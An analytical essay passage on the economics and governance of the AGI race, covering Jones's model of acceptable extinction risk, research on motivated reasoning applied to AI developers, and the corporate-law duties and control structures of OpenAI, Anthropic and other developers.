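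Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for what AI offers. In his first model, each year of using a powerful AI raises consumption per person by a rate g and brings a probability δ that everyone dies. The society should continue for as long as

δ × v ≤ g

Here v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6. If growth is 10% and the risk is 1% a year, another year of AI costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption and raises consumption by 10%, so it is worth having.

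As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and get less out of each extra dollar. At these rates the society should stop when v reaches 10. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

With γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, however rich people already are. Consumption then has to grow 55-fold before v reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a total risk of 33%. With γ = 2, well-being has a ceiling. The society stops after four and a half years, when it is 57% richer and has run a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, it shouldn't start, because the expected loss in the first year would be 12% and the gain only 10%. Jones says the annual risks in this model are "completely made up", and uses them to show how sharply the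 answer changes.

His second model adds longer lives. Society chooses once between adopting AI, with a single immediate risk of extinction, and never adopting it. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, and life expectancy either stays at 100 or doubles to 200. These are the highest risks of extinction worth taking:

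| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, lives twice as long | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ = 2 and Jones's other figures, infinite wealth would justify a risk of only 7.1%, because well-being today is 6 and its ceiling is 7. If living standards would otherwise stand still, gaining that one point would justify a one-in-seven risk. But ordinary growth would bring half of the gain anyway, after allowing for the lower weight the model puts on later years, so the acceptable risk falls to one in fourteen.

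This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. A lower chance of dying from disease can directly offset a higher chance of dying in a catastrophe, since the two are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units".

Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable extinction risk, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. With infinite consumption and γ = 2, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a future that now counts for more. If lifespans double, it rises from 30.4% to 91.2%, because all later generations would live longer too. I think a figure above 90% is more a reason to distrust the calculation than to take the risk.

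Amodei's forecast resembles the column with 10% growth and doubled lives. With γ at 2 or 3, the acceptable risk in that column is 26% to 29%, just above the top of the risk range he gave in 2023. Without longer lives, it is 2% to 5%, well below the bottom of his range. His range also covered catastrophes short of extinction, so his figure for extinction alone may be lower. Even so, the case for going ahead depends heavily on life extension, one of the promises with the weakest arguments behind it.

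The model also compares building AI now with never building it, and leaves out the option of waiting. Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety research has lowered the risk. He doesn't calculate how much lower it would have to be, but by his equations, with γ = 2, 10% growth and doubled lifespans, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk from 10% to about 9.5%. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, which adapts the model for effective altruists, considers pauses directly. Its author corrected an error in August 2025, and with the new code, some pause is optimal in certain cases. So even when the upside is large enough to justify building AGI eventually, it can be better to wait.

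### Whose gamble it is

Some defenders of the current pace of AGI development argue that developers' private incentives already lead them to roughly the right choice. They reason that executives and investors would share in the wealth and longer lives AGI could bring, and would die with everyone else in a catastrophe. On this view, developers proceed because they think the danger is small or the benefits are very large, and their critics disagree with them only about facts and values.

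Jones's first model lends this some support. Its result doesn't depend on population size, so a selfish person with an average share of the gains and losses would choose the same stopping point as someone who cared about all humanity. But developers would receive far more than an average share of the money while facing the same chance of dying as everyone else. A selfish executive would also give no weight to people not yet born, and might want life extension to arrive in time to benefit from it. Competition widens the gap between private and public interest, since it lowers the q that each company takes into account.

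Another objection is that almost none of the people who bear the risk have agreed to it. Jones's calculation is for a planner who adds up everyone's welfare, and nobody has given a technology company that role. People would also disagree about how much risk to accept. Jones points out that the poor would be more willing than the rich to gamble for higher living standards, and that cautious people would refuse risks others might take. Many people also feel that a 10% chance of human extinction is worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones's model treats the two as equivalent, and he accepts that distinguishing them could lower the acceptable risk.

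Amodei worries that some people will opt out of AI-enabled medicine and other advances, but says he doesn't think it would be ethical to coerce them. The same principle of consent should trouble him more when he considers the risks, because nobody can opt out of extinction.

Consent can't mean that every person has a veto, though. If the promises are even partly true, delay would mean that some patients die waiting for a cure, and they haven't agreed to that either. The objection supports a public decision about how much risk to run. The law Amodei proposed in June 2026 would make part of that decision public. Outside experts would test the most powerful models for risks such as biological weapons and loss of control, and the government could block the release of any model it judged unacceptably dangerous. This would let the government refuse a gamble that a company was willing to take, at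 least if the danger came from releasing the model and not from building it.

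## Motivated reasoning among developers

An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and builds AGI anyway may have weighed the evidence fairly, or he may have started out wanting to build it and found reasons afterwards. Admitting the danger doesn't rule out motivated reasoning, because q in the rule for going ahead is only the risk that his own company adds. He can accept that the total risk is high and still reach the conclusion he wants by deciding that rivals would build the same system anyway, or that his company will be more careful than they would.

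### How a wish affects a belief

Bengio and colleagues base their suggestion of motivated reasoning on Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), a review of psychological research. Kunda distinguishes between wanting to be accurate and wanting a particular answer. People who want to be accurate, for instance because they expect to justify their judgment to others, think harder and show fewer biases in many experiments. People who want a particular answer also reason, but their wish affects which memories, beliefs and rules they use.

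In Kunda's account, people who want to believe something try to construct a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they can find enough support for it. The bias enters as they search for that support. A student who wants to believe that she will do well may remember more of her successes than her failures, and may develop a theory of why her personality suits academic work. She doesn't notice that she has used only part of what she knows, or that she could have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to believe it. Wishes also affect how people evaluate evidence, so they may hold an unwelcome finding to a higher standard than a welcome one.

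The need to justify a belief limits this bias. As Kunda puts it, people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", and strong arguments often force them to accept conclusions they dislike. An engineer can hardly persuade himself that a model passed a test it failed. He can much more easily persuade himself that people are unlikely to lose control of a system nobody has built yet, because he has no record of similar cases to check his estimate against.

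In the 1970s, critics of this research pointed out that people could reach self-serving conclusions without any motive. Someone may expect to succeed because they usually have. Similarly, engineers who have fixed most of the problems in their past models may expect to fix the next ones too, and they could be badly wrong even if they had no preferred answer. Researchers can separate the effects of motive and past experience by randomly assigning who has a motive.

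### Experiments with lawsuits and audits

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and various colleagues ran experiments with a simulated lawsuit, which *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes. A motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Two students read the same 27 pages of testimony and background, and the researchers randomly make one the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Each guesses how much a judge who read the same material awarded, and earns money or marks for a close guess. The students then have 30 minutes to settle, and each pays $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without an agreement. If they don't settle, the judge's award of $30,560 applies.

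In the earlier experiments in the series, the plaintiffs' guesses were on average almost twice as high as the defendants'. The students were assigned their roles at random, so their previous beliefs can't explain the gap. Bluffing is also an unlikely explanation, since they gained by guessing accurately.

The bias also depends on when people learn which side they are on. Landeo (2014), in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions*, describes a 1995 version of the experiment in which some students knew their role before reading the case and others learned it only after reading the case and making their guesses. Those who knew beforehand showed more bias and settled less often. This suggests that much of the bias from having a stake arises while people are taking in the evidence.

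The size of the effect is less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Students who knew their role first were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and the Bayesian analysis shifted most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still call the replication successful. A more cautious reading is that it supports the direction of the original result but not its size. They also found that the whole effect on settlement was explained by students weighing the legal arguments in their own favour, which fits Kunda's mechanism.

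In the 1997 experiment, Babcock and colleagues tried to remove the bias. They divided 98 business students into 49 pairs and asked those in about half the pairs to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating.

| | No list | Listed own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between plaintiff's and defendant's guesses | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Average legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

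In the researchers' earlier work, just telling people about the bias made no difference. Students who knew about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Students in an exercise might differ from experienced professionals, but Babcock and Loewenstein again found self-serving judgments in a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, which they review in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997). The closest parallel to a developer assessing its own product, though, is probably an auditor paid by the company it audits.

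Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at one of the four largest American accounting firms five cases that accounting rules didn't clearly settle. Half read that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 4% of the time. The auditors' own valuations also leaned towards the company when it was the client, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

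The increase from 21% to 29% is modest, but the auditors were under little pressure, since the cases were hypothetical, no fee was at stake, and nobody had to face a client. They also had reason to be careful, because the consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias" and all of them had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice.

In two further experiments, Moore and colleagues tested whether people believe their biased judgments or only state them for their clients' benefit. Participants acted as agents for the buyer or seller of a company, and gave a public valuation and then a private one that only the experimenter saw. The researchers paid them for private valuations close to those of an expert panel, but the private valuations were biased too. The researchers conclude that the participants believed their public valuations.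 An earlier paper by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, calls this kind of process "moral seduction", because professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

### From the laboratory to the companies

AI executives have far more at stake than an auditor reading a made-up case, which could make their bias larger. But they would also die in a human extinction, which gives them an unusually strong reason to be accurate. It isn't obvious which effect would be stronger. Paying participants for accuracy in these experiments didn't remove the bias, but the payments were small, at $3 or $6 in one of the auditing experiments. People can also correct a bias more easily when they see its results. Babcock and colleagues think a litigant would have to go to trial many times, and do worse than expected,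 before he blamed his own judgment, but AI executives couldn't learn from repeated extinctions.

The 1997 lawsuit experiment gives a rough idea of how much such a bias could matter. If both sides erred equally, each was wrong by about $10,900, or 36% of the judge's award. In the earlier worked example, a developer waits if it thinks it would add a catastrophe risk of 0.01, and goes ahead if it thinks the figure is below 0.004. Reducing 0.01 by 36% gives 0.0064, so the developer would still wait. A bias of that size would change its decision only if the true risk was between 0.004 and about 0.006. Errors about money may not be comparable to errors about tiny probabilities, and the replication suggests a smaller bias. Still, motivated reasoning can exist without driving the race, unless the decision is close or something makes the bias much larger.

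Colleagues could make it larger. The economist Roland Bénabou shows how in *Groupthink* (2013), a mathematical model of denial in organisations. Everyone in the model chooses whether to work on a shared project, and each person's payoff is

θ × [αe + (1 − α)E]

Here e is the person's own effort, E is the average effort of the others, α is the weight of the person's own effort, and θ is the value of the project, which is negative if the project does harm. When bad news about θ arrives, each person can face it or put it out of mind. People in the model also feel hope and dread about the future, so bad news can distress them before anything has happened.

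Suppose θ is −10 and α is 0.1. If a worker's colleagues face the news, they stop working and E is 0, so she can face it too and expect to lose nothing. If her colleagues are in denial, they carry on and E is 1, so facing the truth means expecting a loss of 9 that she can't prevent. Denial would lead her to work on a harmful project herself, but it is more attractive than it would be if her colleagues faced the news. More generally, Bénabou finds that denial spreads when it harms other people and limits itself when it benefits them. The same organisation can settle into either realism or denial, and both tend to pass down from leaders to subordinates, who suffer from their leaders' mistakes.

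An AGI race meets the main condition of Bénabou's model, because a catastrophe caused by one company would harm the staff of all the others. An employee who expects every rival to continue has much to fear and little power to prevent it. But Bénabou derives his result from assumptions about what people feel, so it shows what could happen in AI companies, not what does happen. The result is also hard to reconcile with leaders who talk openly about catastrophe, unless they don't fully believe what they say.

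### Yudkowsky and Soares on the founders

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suspect at least some developers of motivated reasoning. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superintelligence would kill everybody, and *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the book's website, explains why people are building it anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that self-interest is part of the explanation. An engineer may think his own work hardly changes the chance of disaster, while it brings him a large salary and the company of important people. Elon Musk came close to this reasoning in June 2025, when he said of AI that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. But the two writers think explanations based on self-interest are overdone, and rely more on ordinary human error.

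Yudkowsky and Soares first suggest that AI researchers have grown used to the danger. Structural engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance that a bridge will fail seriously in fifty years, while AI researchers casually compare personal estimates of doom that are often above 10%. That is at least 10,000 times the bridge standard, for a much worse outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to anaesthesia, which by the 1950s killed between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000. The rate stayed there for more than two decades, and anaesthetists had apparently grown used to it because it looked good compared with the rest of surgery. It fell to less than a hundredth of that level after doctors adopted simple monitoring standards.

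The planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how difficult their own projects will be, makes matters worse. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI executives to a contractor who has never built a bridge, dismisses engineers' warnings about the site, and puts the chance of any trouble at no more than 20%. An experienced builder could base that estimate on past bridges, but nobody has experience controlling superintelligences. Yudkowsky and Soares think executives instead become attached to an appealing idea of why the problem will be easy.

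Yudkowsky and Soares tentatively question whether AI leaders feel the concern they profess. They cite the remark, made before the founding of OpenAI, that AI would probably end the world "but in the meantime, there will be great companies". They argue that someone who was really imagining the deaths of his friends and their children would show some grief or horror. They guess that some leaders found the idea of AI ending the world exciting, worried about looking foolish if they dismissed it, and could gain respect and funding by repeating it.

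Their point about who founds companies could hold even if everyone reasoned honestly. Some people in 2015 thought that controlling superintelligence might be very hard, and, they write, "None of them founded OpenAI." The people who did start companies had found a way to believe that things would be fine. Suppose a hundred people estimate the risk a new company would add, the true figure is 0.01, and their guesses scatter evenly around it. If only those who guess below 0.004 start companies, every founder will underestimate the danger, even though the average guess is right.

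Finally, they question the argument that if American companies don't build superintelligence, China will. They say that nobody gave that reason when OpenAI began, and that people who feared both outcomes would at least suggest an international treaty. They conclude, again as a guess, that the argument sounds right but may have little to do with why anyone entered the field.

If Kunda is right that people look for whatever justification is available, we would expect motivated reasoners to keep the same conclusion while their reasons for it change. But a new reason can also be a good one. China's AI companies were much less of a threat to American ones in 2015 than they are now. According to Alexander, there was also an early proposal for cooperation within OpenAI, where Page Hedley, the adviser Amodei hired in 2017, suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international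 body similar to NATO. The proposal's poor reception supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view of OpenAI more than the proposal itself does. Since they wrote, the companies have also begun to call for coordination to slow AI down.

Much of this account describes habituation and inexperience rather than motivated reasoning. Anaesthetists could get used to that death rate without wanting patients to die, and first-time builders can be overconfident about a bridge they don't care about. These problems may need different remedies from motivated reasoning. Taking away an executive's shares could reduce a bias that comes from wanting to be rich, but it wouldn't make an unfamiliar project easier to judge.

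The historical examples are also selective. Yudkowsky and Soares cite Thomas Midgley, who gave himself lead poisoning with the lead he insisted was safe, and the statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker whose findings others used in the 1960s to question whether cigarettes cause cancer. These cases show that brilliant people can be disastrously wrong about dangers close to them, but not how often, because the list leaves out inventors who dismissed a danger and were right.

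### Testing the explanation on developers

The available record suggests that acquiring a stake in AI does not greatly reduce people's estimates of the danger. Amodei was discussing the risk in 2013, before he worked in technology. In 2015, shortly before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Both men were still warning of disaster years after they began running companies. Yudkowsky and Soares's remark about funding weakens the evidence from Altman, because a warning in 2015 could have helped someone about to start a laboratory. The remark is harder to apply to Amodei in 2013.

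The timing in the lawsuit experiment suggests more precisely where to look for bias in Amodei's judgments. He met the basic arguments about superintelligence before he had anything to gain from rejecting them, so he probably judged them relatively fairly. He has had a stake in the answer, however, when judging the behaviour of Anthropic's models and the case for Anthropic's existence. Any bias is therefore more likely to show in his confidence in the company's precautions than in his view of whether AI could be dangerous.

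Alexander claims that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned as those with them. That would count against a large bias in how insiders judge the danger. His main evidence is the 2024 survey of conference researchers, published by the research group AI Impacts, in which 72% wanted AI safety research to get more priority. But he gives no matching figure for company staff, so the survey can't rule out that owning shares makes them less concerned.

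Alexander's other examples are too few to establish motivated reasoning. Three researchers shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. He presents two of them, Hinton and Bengio, as worried experts with no affiliation to a major AI company, although he also says Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the risk. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. This pattern fits motivated reasoning well, but with three people it could easily be a coincidence, and LeCun may have started his company because he wasn't worried.

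People inside one company can also disagree sharply. Alexander describes OpenAI before Amodei left as divided between a faction around Amodei that put safety first and one around Greg Brockman that put business first, and says Brockman usually won. Both men had reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, yet they viewed the danger differently. If the least worried people get their way, a company can act as though the risk were small even when many of its staff think it is large.

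### Who leaves and who stays

Resignations are strong evidence that money doesn't always decide what people believe. Kokotajlo left OpenAI and Coxon left Anthropic despite the equity they stood to lose. Both had a strong financial reason to conclude that their employer was careful enough, but neither did.

People who leave AI companies also tend to give high estimates of the risk from AI. According to Alexander, Kokotajlo puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment nonprofit, later spoke of a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Amodei, who runs an AI company, gave 10% to 25% for a somewhat broader kind of catastrophe. One possible explanation for the difference is that people who stay have a stake in their companies, and would say the same as those who left if they were free to.

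But the people who leave are a selected sample. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, half of whom think the risk is 10% and half 50%, and nobody changes their mind. In one year, 2% of the less worried half and 20% of the more worried half resign. The 110 people who leave have an average estimate of 46%, and the 890 who stay average 28%. The 18-point gap comes entirely from who left, not from biased reasoning. The public hears from an even more selected group, because someone who resigns in alarm is more likely to give interviews than someone who leaves for a better-paid job.

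Researchers who study lawyers have the same difficulty. Lawyers' views of a case lean towards their own side, but as Spamann (2024) points out, lawyers also choose which side to work for. The experiments therefore assign roles at random, but careers in AI are not randomly assigned.

Resigning can also influence what a person believes. Moore and colleagues note that people who have acted against their stated beliefs often revise the beliefs, since they can't change what they have done. Something similar may happen to a researcher who has given up a fortune because of a danger, since he would find it painful to decide later that the danger was small. His resignation is good evidence of what he thought at the time, but weaker evidence that he has weighed everything since then impartially.

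Staff who say the risks are high but stay in their jobs are harder to interpret. Nanda, for instance, says he stays at Google DeepMind because his work reduces the risk. The belief that one's own work helps is welcome and hard to check, and these conditions leave the most room for the motivated reasoning Kunda describes. But a researcher whose work did help would believe the same thing. A critic who calls the belief motivated needs evidence that the work achieves little, and the researcher's salary isn't evidence of that.

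### The critics' own motives

Critics of the companies also have something to lose by admitting a mistake. Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, and have put it in the title of a book. Campaigners need donors who believe in the danger. People who deny the danger, such as LeCun, are in a similar position because they have careers invested in that view.

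The evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares are sincere is strongest for the early years. They recall that people who talked seriously about extinction in 2015 got puzzled looks and little sympathy, so the two had little to gain socially by raising it. They also say the subject is now mainstream in technology circles, so they face less disapproval for holding the view than they did and would probably lose more by giving it up.

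Accusing others of motivated reasoning is an easy way to dismiss unwelcome arguments. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that even expert scientists sometimes judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. He warns against noticing this "only in those who disagree with us". In the lawsuit experiment, students who learned about the bias similarly expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

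Critics and developers may be equally prone to bias, but developers can act on theirs more directly. An executive who underestimates the danger can start training a model, while a critic who overestimates it has to persuade a government or the public before anything happens, and opponents will challenge the critic's claims.

### Measuring the bias directly

Neither Bengio and colleagues nor Yudkowsky and Soares cite a study that measures motivated reasoning in AI developers. The experiments above tested students, auditors and paid volunteers. They make the accusation plausible, because they show that even a small stake in the outcome can bias how honest people judge ambiguous evidence, but they can't show how biased any particular executive is.

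Researchers could adapt the lawsuit experiment by giving staff from several developers the same ambiguous safety report, and randomly telling some that it concerned their own company's model and others that it concerned a rival's. Participants would be paid for accurately predicting how dangerous an independent panel had judged the model to be. If they consistently predicted a more favourable verdict for their own company's model, the difference would be a fairly direct measure of loyalty to an employer, because the version each person read would have been chosen at random.

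Testing the effect of wealth would need a different study design. Employees who do the same job but joined a few months apart can own shares of very different value if the company's valuation jumped in between. Asking them about the danger of AGI before and after the jump would show whether the people who gained most became less worried. The survey would need to include people who had since left, or the departure of the most worried employees would look like a change of mind.

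A company could also borrow Babcock and colleagues' remedy. Before the people who want to release a model estimate its risk, they would write down the best reasons to think its safeguards will fail. Some might raise their estimates only because they guessed that the exercise was meant to make them do so, a problem Babcock and colleagues acknowledge in experiments like theirs. Making the estimates anonymous and rewarding people for correctly predicting what outside testers later find would reduce that problem.

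## Duties to shareholders and pressure from investors

Geoffrey Hinton says that companies have a duty to maximise profits. If he is right, executives who wanted to slow down couldn't lawfully do so for long. Investors can also press a company to hurry without relying on the law, by refusing to fund it or selling its shares. Lawmakers can change a legal duty, but they can't make anyone invest in a company that waits.

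### What directors owe

Delaware law governs the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI, as it does those of most large American companies. Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves properly before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its shareholders rather than themselves. No statute requires a board to earn a set rate of return or take the most profitable option this year.

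Courts also give boards wide discretion. Under the business judgment rule, they presume that directors who informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and acted in good faith made a proper decision. A shareholder who can't rebut that presumption loses, unless the decision had no rational business purpose. Suppose the board of an ordinary AI company holds back a finished model for six months of testing. The delay might cost billions of dollars, but the board could answer that an accident would cost more. A judge would only have to find that argument rational, not agree with it. Anthropic has already made the same argument to investors, writing in its prospectus that a serious incident at any developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

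An Illinois case from 1968, *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, shows how little business justification a company can need for a decision that forgoes profit. The president of the Chicago Cubs refused to install floodlights, reportedly because he thought baseball was a daytime sport and night games would harm the neighbourhood. A shareholder sued over the lost ticket sales. The court dismissed the case and suggested its own business reason for the refusal, which was that a worse neighbourhood might eventually keep fans away.

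People who believe in a strict profit duty usually cite *Dodge v. Ford*, which the Michigan Supreme Court decided in 1919. Henry Ford had stopped paying special dividends, although his company had tens of millions of dollars to spare. He said he wanted to cut prices and employ more people. The Dodge brothers, who owned a tenth of the company and made cars of their own, sued him. The court said that a business corporation exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders and ordered a dividend of about $19 million. But it let Ford go ahead with the expansion the Dodges had tried to stop, because judges "are not business experts".

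*eBay v. Newmark* (2010) is more recent and comes from Delaware. eBay owned 28% of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, whose two controlling shareholders ran it largely as a community service. The two men adopted measures to limit eBay's influence, and the court struck down some of them. It held that they couldn't defend such measures as a way to protect a policy of not maximising the company's value. It didn't order Craigslist to charge more or carry more advertising.

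In both cases the people in control had openly put something else ahead of the other shareholders. A board can therefore usually justify waiting if it can point to some benefit for the company. Its position would be weaker if it admitted that a model was profitable and posed no danger to the company, then cancelled the model for the sake of everyone else.

The Delaware case *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024) deals more directly with harm to outsiders. A Meta shareholder argued that most investors own a little of every large company, so Meta's directors should stop earning profits in ways that damaged the rest of the economy. The court dismissed the claim because directors owe their duties to people as shareholders of that one company. In the rule for going ahead, this caps s, the share of the harm that counts, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the company is worth $1.5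 trillion and the harm is $100 trillion, s is at most 1.5%. Hinton's description of the law is too strong for everyday decisions about testing and timing, but much closer to the truth for the largest harms.

### What a public benefit corporation changes

Delaware introduced the public benefit corporation in 2013. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated public purpose, as Anthropic explains on the cover of its prospectus. The statute doesn't set how much weight each gets. A balancing decision is lawful if the directors are informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would approve it. So directors may count harm to strangers in full, which removes the ceiling on s, but they may also count very little of it.

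Only shareholders can sue to enforce this balance, which excludes the people a model might harm and anyone else the public purpose is meant to benefit. The plaintiffs must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million, whichever is less. Anthropic's listing therefore made it much easier to sue. The Tech Portal values its outstanding shares at about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so 2% would be about $22 billion, whereas $2 million is about 24,000 shares. An investor who wants more profit or a safety campaigner with $2 million could use this right, but either would have to overcome the same deference to the board.

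The wording of a company's purpose also affects what its board can do. Willison (2026) compared Anthropic's corporate documents and found that in 2021 its purpose was to develop AI for humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", which later became humanity's "long term benefit". Both versions commit the company to developing advanced AI responsibly. The board could easily slow development within that purpose, but might have to change the purpose to give up building AI altogether.

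A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. xAI started as a benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and had dropped that status by May 2024, while Elon Musk was accusing OpenAI in court of betraying its mission.

### OpenAI's changes of structure

OpenAI's history is a useful test of the legal duty because its obligations changed several times while it kept building. From 2015 to 2019 it was a nonprofit with no shareholders. It then created a "capped-profit" subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation" and that the company had no obligation to make a profit.

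When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its governing documents put its mission first. A legal duty to maximise shareholders' profits therefore wasn't what pushed it to start the commercial race in chatbots.

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and more than 700 of roughly 770 threatened to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The money probably influenced the staff, but loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain its decision may have too. The crisis shows that directors who have legal power and no duty to investors may still be unable to use that power if the staff refuse to go along. The board hadn't said it was acting to slow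 development, so what would happen if a board tried to do that is still unknown.

Investors then helped change OpenAI's structure. Investors in its October 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if it didn't convert within two years. SoftBank, which led the April 2025 round, could cut its investment to as little as $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI completed the change in October 2025. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and Microsoft about 27%. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

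The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, set conditions before agreeing not to object. On safety and security, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The Foundation's safety committee can require safeguards and halt the release of a model, and the Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them. OpenAI's board therefore has less of a profit duty in safety decisions than the board of an ordinary public benefit corporation. But the rule helps only if the directors, most of whom at first also sat on the Foundation's board, recognise that a question concerns safety. Launching two months early to match a rival, for example, can look like a commercial decision.

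Jesse Fried of Harvard Law School argues that the restructuring doesn't solve the underlying problem, according to Fortune (2026). He and Idan Reiter studied companies that give guardians of their mission the power to override investors. They found only OpenAI, Anthropic and Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board fought its owner, Unilever, for years. Three cases are too few to show that such arrangements fail, but none has yet been a lasting success under pressure.

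Musk, who had helped to fund OpenAI's nonprofit, sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its charitable purpose for profit. Fortune reports that a federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, after former directors testified that Altman had misled them. The verdict left OpenAI's new structure in place. It is not evidence of a duty to maximise profit, because nobody in the case was trying to make OpenAI earn more.

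### Who can outvote whom

| Developer | Legal form | Control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation | The Foundation appoints the directors |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Founders hold 50.1% of the general vote; a trust elects four of seven directors |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary corporation | Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes |
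| Meta | Ordinary corporation | Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary corporation | Musk holds most of the votes |

Ordinary shareholders can't easily remove the people in charge of any of these companies. In 2022, for example, Meta's shares lost more than 60% of their value, and a prominent investor publicly urged its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, to cut spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. Zuckerberg responded to the market by dismissing thousands of employees, but he didn't give way on virtual reality, the project he cared about most. That division's annual loss grew from about $14 billion to about $16 billion the next year. The investor was asking Meta to spend less, so shareholders don't always want a company to go faster.

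Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate, but Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the financially disinterested trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust. That would give final control to people with a great deal of money at stake. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the personal motive, although they could still want more money to give away. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares lapse, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company after that, but thinks it looks more like a body for good governance than one for AI safety.

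Founder control protects a company from its shareholders but not from its founders' own ambitions. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) compares Anthropic's stated purpose with Google's old motto, "Don't be evil". Google listed its shares in 2004. Within eight years the Federal Trade Commission had twice charged it with violating users' privacy, and it paid a record $22.5 million penalty to settle the second case without admitting wrongdoing. Its founders, Page and Brin, controlled the votes throughout, so if commercial interests did erode the motto, it wasn't because outside shareholders outvoted them.

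### Could Anthropic afford to wait a year?

Even if a board is free to wait, the company still has to pay for what it has committed to buy. Some of the largest contracts behind Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments can't be cancelled, so it has to pay for that computing whether it uses it or not. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that Anthropic will pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary, which owns a direct competitor, about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity in their agreements is available. That is $37 billion a year, or 55% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate.

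Suppose Anthropic released no stronger model for a year. It had $131.8 billion at the end of September 2026. The share offering added about $79.4 billion, and six technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately, giving it roughly $237 billion to draw on. Its costs in the third quarter were $17.5 billion, or $70 billion a year. It also had $69.8 billion of commitments due within twelve months. Assuming none of those commitments are already counted in its costs, it would spend $140 billion over the year.

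| Revenue during the year | Shortfall | Money left |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at the third-quarter rate ($68 billion) | $72 billion | $165 billion |
| Half that ($34 billion) | $106 billion | $131 billion |
| None | $140 billion | $97 billion |

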